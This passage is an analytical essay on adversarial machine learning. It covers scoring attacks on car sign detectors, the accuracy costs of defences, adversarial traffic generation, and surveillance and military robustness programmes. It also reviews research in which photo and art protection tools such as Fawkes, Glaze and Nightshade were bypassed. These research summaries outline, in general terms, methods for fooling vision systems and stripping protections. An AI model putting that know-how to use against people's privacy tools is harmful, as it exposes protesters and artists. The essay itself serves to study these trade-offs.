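$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{phantom}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

If an attacker has five chances and the attack works half the time on each, the attacker will hide a real sign 3% of the time, because all five attempts must succeed, and create a phantom sign 97% of the time, because only one must. A paper that reported only the average success rate over video frames would give 50% for both.

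Wang and colleagues used these formulas to rescore attacks whose designers knew everything about the detector. The scores of three attacks that hide signs fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 47.5% to 5.2%, and from 87.1% to 45.1%. A phantom-sign attack from the same paper as the third scored 87.6%, and 64.2% on unfamiliar detectors. Phantom signs may therefore be the more serious threat, but the researchers did not test them on the four cars. The independence assumption also exaggerates the contrast, because the same sticker in the same light will tend to fool a detector repeatedly or not at all.

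Memory doesn't explain the results on the real cars very well. The attacks succeeded against only one car, which did store stop signs in memory, and the only car without memory resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and their evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

The slow driving may have made the cars look safer than they are. A car covers 50 metres, roughly the distance from which the tests started, in about 22 seconds at 5 miles an hour and in less than four at 30. Under the researchers' formula, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed many more times in a row at the lower speed, so some attacks that failed on the roof might work on an ordinary road.

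### Whether the defence works and who installs it

Defences often do worse in independent tests than their inventors reported. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed this for 18 published defences. A common cause is that the inventors tested against a weak attack. One warning sign is a defence that seems to do better against a stronger attacker, such as one who can see inside the model, than against a weaker one. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so the test can't have used the stronger attacker's best attack.

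A defence can also pass the test it was designed for and fail a slightly different one. Mądry and colleagues' network for recognising handwritten digits had withstood many attacks that made small changes to pixels. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digits legible, the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test they drew a random line across the image, as a person with a marker pen could do to a road sign, and half the time they needed no more than six tries to cause an error.

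A car's defence also has to work as part of the whole system. If the car remembers the signs it detects, a defence against hidden signs needs to succeed only once on the way to the junction, while a defence against phantom signs must succeed every time. Wang and colleagues point this out but leave testing defences to later work. Measuring robust accuracy on single images does not test either case.

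Adoption is harder to judge from outside, because carmakers keep their software secret. Wang and colleagues reported their results to all the manufacturers, including the maker of the vulnerable car, but do not say whether any of them made changes. They suggest that commercial systems may be more vulnerable than academic ones partly because carmakers are slow to adopt new designs. An author could support a claim of adoption by working with a carmaker, or by showing that the defence runs fast enough on a car's hardware. A carmaker will also want to know how much the defence worsens performance in ordinary driving.

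### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training is worth accepting only if attacks are common enough. Take an invented example in which a standard model gets 1% of clean inputs and 90% of attacked inputs wrong, and a robust model gets 3% and 40% wrong. If a share *q* of all inputs are attacked, the robust model makes fewer errors when

$$0.03(1-q)+0.40q \;<\; 0.01(1-q)+0.90q$$

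Moving the clean errors to one side and the attacked errors to the other gives

$$0.02(1-q) \;<\; 0.50q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \;>\; \frac{0.02}{0.52}\approx 3.8\%$$

The robust model is better only if attackers have altered more than about one sign in 26, a far higher share than any road network is likely to have.

Errors differ in how much harm they do, however. An attacker can choose a busy junction, while ordinary errors happen anywhere. If an error on an attacked input does *k* times as much harm as an error on a clean one, the attacked errors count *k* times and the condition becomes

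$$q \;>\; \frac{0.02}{0.02+0.50k}$$

| Harm of an attacked error, relative to a clean one (*k*) | Share of inputs that must be attacked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.40% |
| 100 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The same calculation can show how harmful an attacked error must be for the defence to be worthwhile. If one sign in 100,000 is attacked, then over 100,000 signs the robust model makes about 2,000 extra errors on ordinary signs and prevents, on average, half an error on the attacked one. An error on an attacked sign would have to be about 4,000 times as harmful as one on an ordinary sign to justify the defence. An author need not know *q* or *k* exactly, but could say which values would make the defence worthwhile and whether they are believable.

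The invented example favors the robust model by assuming that attacks nearly always beat the standard one. On the commercial cars, attacks succeeded roughly 7% of the time. If attacks on the standard model succeed at that rate, and the robust model's error rate is 3% on both attacked and clean signs, the robust model is better only if more than a third of all signs are attacked, assuming that errors on both kinds of sign are equally harmful. The error rates should also be measured per sign, not per video frame, since a car that remembers signs can recover from many missed frames.

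Gilmer and colleagues give a break-even point based on results that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had published for one undefended and two defended models. The more robust of the defended models beat the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The second defended model was more accurate than the first on clean inputs and more robust than the undefended model, but at every rate of attack one of the other two did better.

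Gilmer and colleagues add that a lazy attacker can alter nothing and wait for an ordinary input that the model gets wrong. In the invented example, the robust model gives this attacker three times as many opportunities. They conclude that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should count as making a system less secure, unless its authors can argue otherwise.

Ian Goodfellow, who helped to invent adversarial training and was one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a separate passage. In Goodfellow's view, it matters for security whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it at will and reuse it on other models. A car that misreads one sign in a hundred by chance is less useful to an attacker than one that misreads a sign whenever the attacker puts a sticker on it. This is a good reason to set *k* well above 1. But robust accuracy measures performance when an attacker is always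 present, which Goodfellow also thought was an unrealistic assumption in most cases.

### Failures that need no attacker

Researchers can reply that attacks are worth studying even if nobody ever carries one out, because they expose mistakes that cars will also make in ordinary traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which describes a training method called ADV-0, provides some of the best evidence for this. The "attacker" in ADV-0 controls another vehicle in a simulator. It can cut in or brake in ways that make the self-driving car fail, but it cannot use stickers or change pixels.

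ADV-0 starts from real traffic recordings and generates 32 possible paths for the other vehicle. It estimates how badly the self-driving car would do against each path, then picks among them at random, strongly favoring the harmful ones. It trains the generator to produce harmful paths more often, with a penalty for straying too far from realistic traffic. This training alternates with training the self-driving car against the generated paths. Cars trained only on the original recordings crashed in 17% of ordinary test scenes and in 41% of scenes that ADV-0 had altered.

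Training against the generated traffic also improved ordinary driving. Averaged over six learning algorithms, the crash rate on unaltered test scenes was 15.9% after ADV-0 training and 20.9% after training on recordings alone. Since there was no trade-off like the one in the invented example, the method can be justified without a minimum rate of attacks. The developers also tested the cars on dangerous scenes from real recordings, such as near-collisions. When other cars reacted to it, the ADV-0-trained car had near misses in 63% of these scenes, against 90% for the car trained on recordings. Both cars still drove very badly by human standards. The experiment compares training methods and does not show that any product is safe.

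Searching for harmful paths seems to have helped. Performance fell when the developers weakened the preference for harmful paths until the choice was almost random. It also fell when they always picked the most harmful path, probably because those paths were too hard for the car early in training.

But researchers can find natural failures without an attacker. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, removed other vehicles from simulated scenes at random. This should make driving easier, but the driving models did worse, apparently because they relied on the presence of cars that were irrelevant to their route.

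Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to read out where it predicted nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. One of their models covered 99% of the distance to its goals on average, but in near-collisions the models often recognised the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, the planned route usually became safer. They read these plans out of the network, so this doesn't prove that the car would have avoided a crash.

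The reply is therefore convincing for attacks that resemble real traffic, and much less so for tiny changes to pixels. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences against small pixel changes did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. An author who expects such a defence to help in rain or fog should test it in those conditions and compare it with a model trained on ordinary bad weather.

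### How driving papers describe their own misuse

ADV-0 produces scenarios that make self-driving cars fail, which help car developers but could also help someone who wants to cause a crash. Its developers address this risk in a few lines of the impact statement in the March 2026 version of *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*. The statement begins much like ICML's ready-made text. It then says that attack generation "could theoretically be repurposed" by people with malicious intent, but that the developers do not identify any specific negative consequences because the attacks stay in simulation.

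That was close to a contradiction. The developers fix it in another version, which includes the NeurIPS checklist, by saying they identify no specific risks "beyond this potential dual-use concern", but they still do not describe the concern.

Simulation protects people during the experiment, but it does not restrict what readers do afterwards. ADV-0 generates a path for another vehicle, and a person can drive that path. The developers report that the generated traffic can make a car stall at a junction without any collision, which might interest someone who wanted to block driverless taxis. That person would need the taxi's software or recordings of how it reacts, and stopping in front of the taxi would be much easier. The risk is probably small, and the developers could have said so and given these reasons. They could also have mentioned that their code is not public, which they disclose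 only in the checklist. They also do not discuss other owners of driverless vehicles, such as an army whose trucks must keep moving when people try to stop them.

The existence of easier attacks is a fair argument for publishing ADV-0, but authors who make this argument should accept that easier attacks also make a defence against stickers less valuable.

Wang and colleagues needed to be more careful because they had found attacks that work on a car people can buy. They kept the altered signs out of sight of public roads, made sure nobody else was on the roof, and informed the manufacturers. They name five car models without revealing which four they tested, but their list of the signs each tested car can read narrows the possibilities. They promise to release their code and data, but in their discussion of ethics they do not say whether the release will include the two patterns that worked,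 which anyone could print.

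## Asking who is harmed when surveillance and weapons become harder to fool

Many people have a good reason to stop a camera from recognising them, so researchers who develop defences for face recognition, person detection or military targeting have to ask who would want to fool the system, and what happens to those people when they no longer can. Researchers working on self-driving cars can usually treat the attacker as a wrongdoer, because hardly anyone has a good reason to stop a car from reading a road sign.

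### Reading a threat model from the attacker's side

A threat model already describes what the attacker does, such as covering part of their face to avoid a match in a police database. The author can keep that action, drop the word "attacker" and list the people who might do it: a robber, a protester, a journalist meeting a source, or someone wearing a scarf in cold weather. For each of them, the author then asks what the operator will do with a correct match, and whether the person has another way to object, such as a court or an election.

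Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argued for asking such questions. They point out that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. The people under surveillance often have little say in whether anyone uses the system, and opting out can be absurd. Clearview AI, which collects face images from the internet, required people who wanted to opt out to send a picture of their government identification.

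The table lists three kinds of attack that Albert and colleagues think can serve good ends. The last column gives their examples, and the middle column adds the kind of attacker a security team is more likely to have in mind.

| What the defence prevents | Someone it is meant to stop | Someone else it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a face or a photo so that software misses it | A robber avoiding identification | A photographer who wants to post pictures of a protest without exposing the people in them |
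| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | A snoop checking whether a neighbour is in a clinic's data | A person who wants to know whether they can sue a face recognition company for using their picture |
| Recovering a model or the private information in it | A competitor copying a product | A researcher checking whether a lender's decisions depend on race or gender |

The second defence is harder to judge than the first because it also protects the people in the data. A clinic's patients benefit if nobody can find out that they are in its records, but the same defence could hide a company's misuse of photos. In the lending case, Albert and colleagues say that an attack may be one of the only ways to find discrimination. That depends on the country, because a regulator may be able to demand the model, and researchers can sometimes submit matched applications that differ only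 in the applicant's race. An author should check whether such a route exists before counting the loss of the attack as a serious harm.

### From masks to gait recognition

Defences can also set off a contest between the people a system watches and the people who run it. Albert and colleagues describe one in four steps:

1. A surveillance state uses face recognition against a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks.
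2. The state adopts recognition methods that cope with partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns designed to fool the software.
3. The state uses a robustness toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu to defend against the clothing. The protesters switch to 3D-printed glasses designed to fool face recognition.
4. The state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or their gait, the way they walk.

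This scenario does not describe a real protest. Albert and colleagues call it "not-so-hypothetical", but admit that protesters in adversarial glasses may seem far-fetched. They cite a published method or tool for nearly every step, which shows that an engineer could attempt the step but not that a police force has taken it.

The last step also fits their argument less well than the others. The state turns to gait recognition because the glasses worked, so the escalation follows from a successful attack rather than a successful defence. If the defence in step 2 had been perfect, the protesters would have lost at once and the state would have had no need to study how they walk. Researchers who publish a defence should therefore worry mainly about exposing people who are hiding, while those who publish a disguise should consider that it may push the operator toward more invasive methods. A state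 with enough money might also buy gait recognition whatever the protesters wear.

### What protesters did in Hong Kong

Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 tried to avoid being recognized in public. Privacy International's *Facial recognition increases risk for Hong Kong street protesters* reports that police began treating every protest as an illegal assembly, which could mean up to ten years in prison. By October, police had arrested more than 2,000 people. Protesters hid behind umbrellas, masks, balaclavas and helmets, and some destroyed cameras. CNN reported that they also bought new SIM cards and single-journey subway tickets to avoid being identified through their phones and travel cards.

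Some protesters pointed lasers at the police. A popular tweet described the lasers as a weapon against face recognition, but a former British police officer with experience in surveillance told BuzzFeed News for *Facial Recognition And Undercover Cops* that the lasers were more likely just blocking the view. Umbrellas block the view too. Neither method depends on a flaw in a model, and adversarial training cannot recover a face that the camera never captured. But masks leave part of the face visible, and a model trained on covered faces could use that part.

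The government responded with a law banning masks, including face paint, which Fortune (2019) noted can defeat recognition software. Police could then charge people on the spot for covering their faces. Steve Tsang, director of the SOAS China Institute in London, told Fortune that the ban would make protesters easier to recognise in pictures and so easier to arrest later.

The ban weakens the case that a published defence would have made much difference to these protesters, because a government that can punish people for wearing masks has less need of software that masks can't fool. However, officers have to catch a masked person to enforce a ban, while they can use a robust model to search recordings of the whole crowd months later. Under a law against disguises, police could also use the second box that the patch-resistant detector draws to decide whom to stop, even if they had no idea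 who the person was.

One city's experience in 2019 suggests that people who fear recognition mostly use cheap things they already own, though it is weak evidence of how well any disguise works against today's software. An author who wants to know whether a defence would expose such people should test it on masks, scarves and face paint as well as on computed patterns.

### How vision research reaches surveillance patents

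Authors could reply that police use of their method is a remote possibility. Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues measured how often papers on computer vision, which interprets images and video, lead to patents that could serve surveillance. Their Nature study, *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, which Nature Asia (2025) summarised for journalists, covered more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading vision conference from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

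The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. Researchers in the United States and China wrote by far the most. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, for example by detecting faces or limbs, following shoppers or analysing homes and streets.

The 90% figure covers more than surveillance research, because a detector that stops a car from hitting pedestrians also extracts data about people. Some of the fivefold rise in papers reflects the growth of the field, since the conference published many more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s. A patent shows that somebody saw a use and wanted to own it, but not that anyone deployed the technology. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says only that most of the patents "can be used"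 in surveillance technologies. The study also covers computer vision in general and does not single out work on robustness.

NeurIPS asks authors about direct paths to harm, and thousands of patents document such a path from computer vision research to surveillance. These patents are enough to shift the burden of explanation to authors, and an author who tests a defence on images of people and calls surveillance unforeseeable is ignoring them. Authors can make a more specific check in an afternoon by looking up the patents that cite the two or three earlier methods on which their defence builds, and seeing who owns those patents and what they describe.

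Kalluri and colleagues also found that papers often call people "objects", which can hide what the research is for. Robustness papers use the same wording, which comes from object detection. A reader who wants to know whether a robust "object detector" finds people may have to check the categories in its training data.

### Defences for military systems

The path from robustness research to the military is easier to trace because the military paid for some of the work. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences that work against broad classes of attack. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) used the familiar example of a self-driving car misreading a stop sign, and declared that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues objected that DARPA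 never explained whom the systems should be safe from.

Five years later, Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, gave the example of a well-designed sticker that might make software mistake a tank for a school bus. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA had by then passed some of GARD's defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which spreads the use of AI through the armed forces. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD's final year.

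Much of what GARD produced is public. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a platform for testing defences, a toolbox for building and evaluating them, a dataset of physical patches that fool object detectors, and training materials. Researchers at IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and elsewhere made these resources. Turek said that the open tools would strengthen defences everywhere and that the Pentagon could customise them for its own needs. Hospitals, foreign armies and secret police forces can use the tools too, so researchers who add a method to such a toolbox are supplying all of these users.

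A second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whether attacks work on military equipment under battlefield conditions. DARPA wants a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with repeated exercises. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems, a defence company, won a $3.9 million contract to develop tools for SABER.

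DARPA's reason for the programme is that researchers had tested attacks mostly in simulations or controlled physical settings. Its *SABER* page states that nobody had practically demonstrated them in operational settings. The military benefit of a defence is therefore as uncertain as the benefit for cars, and so is the harm to anyone who might have escaped a weapon by fooling it. An author should not describe the benefit as proven and the harm as speculative when both depend on the same unproven attacks.

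These questions are becoming more pressing because the Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone projects under a single Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new command of this kind needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if no legislation came. The plan is for cheap unmanned systems that industry can build in large numbers. Such systems need not choose their own targets, so the plan does not show how many would depend on a model's judgment.

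International rules will probably come later, if at all. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to work on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. The weapons convention that hosts the talks requires consensus, so any country can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Until there is an accord, researchers cannot assume that international law will keep their defences out of the weapons that worry them most.

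### Whether security is good in itself

Some researchers think they do not need to sort good systems from bad ones. Evtimov and colleagues, who studied deployed systems at Microsoft, acknowledge in their impact statement that their advice could make it harder to resist harmful systems, such as face recognition for illegitimate surveillance. But they argue that improving the security of software is "a goal in and of itself" and will ultimately do far more good than harm.

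That reply combines two claims, that security is a goal in itself and that it does more good than harm. If the first is true, security is worth having even in a system that does only harm, which few people would accept about a server that a gang uses for fraud. The second is a prediction, and Evtimov and colleagues give no evidence for it.

A better argument, close to theirs, is that a general habit of fixing flaws is sensible because hospitals, banks, police forces and criminals all run much the same operating systems and web browsers. Security researchers couldn't withhold a fix from criminals without leaving everyone else exposed too. The argument is good for software that nearly everybody uses, and probably for a general training method. It is much weaker for a model that searches crowds for faces, because a typical hospital has no use for one.

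Evtimov and colleagues also advise engineers to make an attack cost more than it is worth, since no system is perfectly secure. This affects attackers differently depending on how much money they have. Suppose that a defence raises the price of a working disguise from $10 to $1,000. A foreign intelligence service will still buy one, but a student on the way to a demonstration will not. The defence then works best against people with the least money, and in the case of surveillance they may have the best reasons to hide.

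They also propose a public database of failures, to which anyone working on object detection could submit videos of important objects that a detector missed. Every carmaker could learn from a video of a missed object such as a child behind a parked van. But the database would also accept a video of a protester whose jacket defeated a person detector, and surveillance companies could use it to train their systems. The database's operators could reduce this problem by accepting road scenes and excluding deliberate disguises, but would then lose the attacks that the database was partly meant to collect.

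### Criminals hide too

The comparison between the protester and the robber can support either side. If a system cannot tell them apart, a defence that exposes the protester also exposes the robber, and an author may reasonably count exposing the robber as a benefit. Some Hong Kong protesters would have accepted part of the comparison. One told Varsity, a student magazine there, that hiding was not a matter of privacy: "what we are doing is breaking the law".

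However, governments decide what counts as a crime, and this one treated every protest as illegal. People who had broken no law also had reasons to hide. A 22-year-old volunteer first aider told CNN that police might blame her for a crime she had not committed, or that someone might identify her online and put her family at risk. A more accurate model would protect her from being mistaken for somebody else, but not from being correctly identified at the scene.

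Robust recognition probably also changes less for a robber than for a protester. Police investigating a robbery can interview witnesses, look for fingerprints and trace the money. They could never have done this for each of 50,000 people at a march, but automatic recognition lets them try to identify everyone there. Albert and colleagues make the related argument that the combination of scale and readable records attracts governments that want to control large populations.

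Authors can often narrow the dispute by saying which task they mean. Checking that a person at a bank's login screen matches the picture on their own identity card differs from searching a crowd for anyone on a list. The attempts to fool ID.me's face checks targeted the first task, and most people would want them to fail. Authors who test a defence only on identity checks can fairly claim that benefit, but they should add that the same face model may work for searching crowds.

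### Would a robust weapon make fewer mistakes?

Perhaps the most serious reply is that an army that already has autonomous weapons may kill fewer civilians if enemies cannot confuse those weapons. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop warn that deception could let adversaries take control of autonomous systems, and a defence that prevented this would protect people nearby. Red-team exercises could also save lives by showing commanders that a system is not ready.

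But a defence may reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. An enemy who hides tanks may cause a model to classify a tank as a school bus, so the army misses a target. Engineers who defend against that enemy have a reason to make the model more likely to classify apparent school buses as tanks, which could lead the army to attack a real school bus and kill children.

In an invented example, a drone's camera passes over 990 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks, five of them disguised. The standard model misses all five disguised tanks and mistakes about one civilian vehicle (0.1%) for a tank. The defended model misses only one disguised tank but mistakes about five civilian vehicles (0.5%) for tanks. Both models make about six errors in 1,000, so their overall accuracy is the same, but the defended model puts five times as many civilian vehicles in danger. A real defence might reduce both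 kinds of error. An author who claims that it will should report the two error rates separately, and test on ordinary vehicles as well as disguised ones.

More accurate weapons may also be used more. DARPA hopes that SABER will allow soldiers to trust AI to complete their mission, and commanders who trust a weapon are likely to use it more often. If a defence halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target and commanders order three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises by half. A lower error rate in a laboratory is therefore not yet evidence of fewer deaths, though this doesn't prove that robust weapons are worse than fragile ones.

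### Human rights checks on customers

Albert and colleagues look to the spyware industry, whose products governments have used against activists, for remedies. They want companies that sell machine learning systems to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set standards for preventing and remedying abuses. Companies would investigate customers, refuse governments with poor human rights records, and decline to harden a system against people such as protesters. They would also design products that record customers' use and any attacks, or that shut down when misuse is detected. Engineers who secure these products would ask how customers use them.

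Refusing to harden a system for a particular customer is the most promising of these proposals, because it targets the harm directly and still lets the company sell defences to carmakers. But it works best when the customer needs the company's experts, and a police force with a public toolbox and a modern coding agent needs them less than it would have in 2020. Judging customers by their government's record is cruder, because it would miss a police force that decided to identify everyone at one demonstration in a country with a good record.

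The design proposals also have problems. A log of attacks on a face recognition system records people's attempts to hide from it. An independent auditor could use the log to expose abuse, but the police could use it to find the people who wore disguises. Attackers could trigger a shutdown mechanism, and few armies would buy a weapon that its manufacturer could switch off.

The authors write that none of these ideas is perfect, and that experience with spyware shows how hard it is to stop systematic abuses through voluntary practices. Customer checks also don't restrict the use of a defence that researchers have published with free code, because it has no customers to check.

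Researchers sometimes have something like a customer in the organisation that funds their work, which for many attack and defence papers at NeurIPS 2020 was the military. Before accepting such money, a researcher can ask which systems will use the defence, whom those systems watch or target, and whether the researcher may publish tests of the harm to civilians. A researcher who refuses at that stage can still affect what the funder gets, which is rarely possible once the code is public.

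## Checking whether a defence defeats tools that protect photos and art

Some people alter their photos and art with public tools to keep models from using them. Anyone can train a model on the altered images, so researchers can measure the harm of defeating these tools more directly than the harm of a better person detector, where they can only guess how many protesters would be exposed. Experiments since 2021 have found that the tools often fail once a model's owner adapts, and sometimes when the owner just uses a different model.

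### Three kinds of protection

Fawkes, released in July 2020, and LowKey, released in January 2021, alter face photos before people post them. A typical recognition system turns each photo into a list of numbers, with similar lists for photos of the same face, and identifies a new photo by finding the closest stored list. The tools change a person's posted photos so that their lists no longer resemble those of the real face. When a security camera later takes an ordinary picture of that person, the system should identify them as somebody else. The tools have no access to the system they have to fool, so they compute the changes using other face models and depend on those changes also working against that system.

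Glaze is a tool that protects an artist's style from imitation. Anyone with a handful of an artist's works can fine-tune a free image generator such as Stable Diffusion, training it a little further until it imitates the artist. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding barely visible "style cloaks" to the works, so that a model processes them as if they were in a different style. The Glaze Project, which distributes the tool, gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model might process as an abstract painting like Jackson Pollock's. Nightshade, from the same group, goes further and corrupts the link between words and pictures in a model trained on the altered images. People have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

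Other methods create "unlearnable examples" by altering whole datasets so that models learn almost nothing useful from them. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) compared eight of these methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. After ordinary training on the altered pictures, models classified only 12% to 18% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

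### A posted picture cannot change

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with many rounds. In each round, people alter and post new pictures, and a company copies them and trains on everything it has gathered. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but nobody can change a picture the company already has. Once the company finds a method that resists an old tool, it can train on the old pictures alone and ignore newer ones. A better tool then comes too late to protect the people in the old pictures, because their faces still look similar ten years later.

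The researchers conclude that there can be no arms race, because the company needs to win only once. They borrow terms from security research, calling the person posting photos the "attacker" and the company the "defender", although they remark that the company is the one invading someone's privacy.

A protester who wears a patterned patch in front of a camera is in a better position, because the camera's owner has already chosen a model and the protester can adapt the patch to it.

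### Tests on face photos

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They ran each experiment 20 times, each time with a different celebrity as the protected person. A tool altered all of that person's "posted" pictures, about 70% of the total, and the researchers then tried to identify the person from the unaltered ones. The tools worked well against a standard face model, which misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, and unprotected people only 8% of the time.

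The researchers then trained the model on both altered and ordinary pictures of other people. Afterwards, it made no more mistakes on protected people than on anyone else. This is easier than adversarial training because the alterations are already fixed. Another model learned to tell altered photos from ordinary ones, with precision and recall of 99.8%.

Some models resisted the tools without any such training. Fawkes 1.0, an updated version, caused errors 100% of the time on the face model it targeted but failed against MagFace, another face model. It also failed against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had trained further on ordinary photos of faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not CLIP. The CLIP result matters to people who develop general robustness methods, because OpenAI hadn't built CLIP to defeat privacy tools. The researchers described CLIP as remarkably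 robust to altered images.

They offer these results as evidence that a company can wait for better models, but the dates don't fit that argument very well. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so a company need not have waited at all. A separate test on general image models is better evidence that waiting can work, because alterations computed on the leading models of 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

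Upgrading gave early users of Fawkes little extra protection. When half of a person's pictures carried the original protection and half the new one, the face model that version 1.0 targeted had an error rate of only 6%. Having even one unaltered picture online, as many people do, also weakened the protection considerably.

A company might still reject a robust model that is slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by using the robust model only when MagFace, the more accurate one, was unsure, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone. Their photos were neatly cropped and only one person at a time used a protection tool, so the exact error rates may not hold for pictures from the web, but the company would still have the advantage of acting after people have posted their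 photos.

### Tests on art

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected works by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, both in the ordinary way and with four methods meant to get round the protection. They then generated pictures of ten subjects.

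Five online workers compared each picture based on protected art with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected works, judging style and quality separately. The score is the share of votes for the picture based on protected art, averaged across style and quality. It would be about 0% if the protection always spoiled the imitation, and 50% if it made no difference.

The best single method had a median score above 40% against every tool. It did about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), and used only techniques that predated the protection tools. Even ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to get round the protection, scored 30% against Glaze, although Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attributed the difference to small differences between their fine-tuning script and the one Glaze's developers had used.

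They say that forgers can easily bypass all the tools, but scores of 42% and 43.5% are still below 50%, though close to it, and some artists kept much more protection than others. The researchers also report a "best-of-4" score, which counts whichever method did best on each picture. By that score, imitations of protected art beat imitations of unprotected art. This comparison is unfair because a forger with unprotected art can also make several attempts. If every vote were a coin toss and the same five votes both chose and scored the winner, the best of four independent attempts would average about 72%.

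Hönig and colleagues used judges who weren't artists, because most artists they approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that ordinary people are the potential customers. That is reasonable if the harm is lost sales, but it leaves open whether an artist would recognise the style.

The Glaze Project thanked the researchers for warning it before publication and confirmed that their best method significantly weakened version 1 of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method often destroys details of the art along with the protection, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast work. It later acknowledged that the researchers' own code produced better pictures than its first attempt to reproduce the method. It also released Glaze 2.1, which it describes as stronger.

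An updated protection tool cannot protect works that forgers have already copied. Artists may still gain more from an update than people who want to hide their faces do, because an artist's style can change and future paintings aren't online yet. But Hönig and colleagues point out that older works with weak or no protection help a forger considerably.

### Adversarial training on data made hard to learn from

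*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes another way to make a dataset hard to learn from. It also gives results for adversarial training, the most relevant test for researchers who develop robustness methods. The table shows accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures. The limit, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Limit during adversarial training | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained on protected pictures |
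|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.31% | 78.15% |
| 4 | 86.41% | 83.36% |
| 8 | 80.59% | 79.25% |
| 16 | 60.15% | 58.23% |

At a limit of 8, the protection lowers the model's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, and the model's owner can choose the limit. The best accuracy on protected pictures is 83.4%, about five points below the best on ordinary pictures but far above the 12% to 18% that ordinary training achieved on similar protected data.

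The developers accept that adversarial training is a strong countermeasure against nearly all data of this kind, but they call the extra computation it requires "a practical victory". Their test ran seven attack steps before each training step, so training took roughly eight times the usual computation. That might deter a hobbyist, but it is unlikely to deter a company training a model on small photographs. Researchers who publish faster forms of adversarial training also reduce the computation needed to defeat the protection, and they should count this among their paper's effects.

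Newer alterations may resist defences better than older ones. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) compares its own design with four earlier ones under adversarial training and reports that its own is the most effective. A defence that works against one kind of protected data may therefore fail against another.

In practice, only some people will protect their pictures. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) tested this case. When its own method was applied to 10%, 20% or 30% of the pictures, the model was only slightly less accurate than one trained on clean data. The model learned little from the protected pictures, which is enough for someone who just doesn't want to contribute, but stopping the model from working at all would require nearly everyone to protect their pictures.

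### LightShed and the tools of 2026

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the public tools to make their own protected images and trained a system to recognise and remove the alterations. It detected 99.98% of images protected with Nightshade and never mistook an ordinary image for a protected one. The system also worked against several other tools, including Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to the regular structure the alterations share, and suggests that more varied alterations might be harder to remove.

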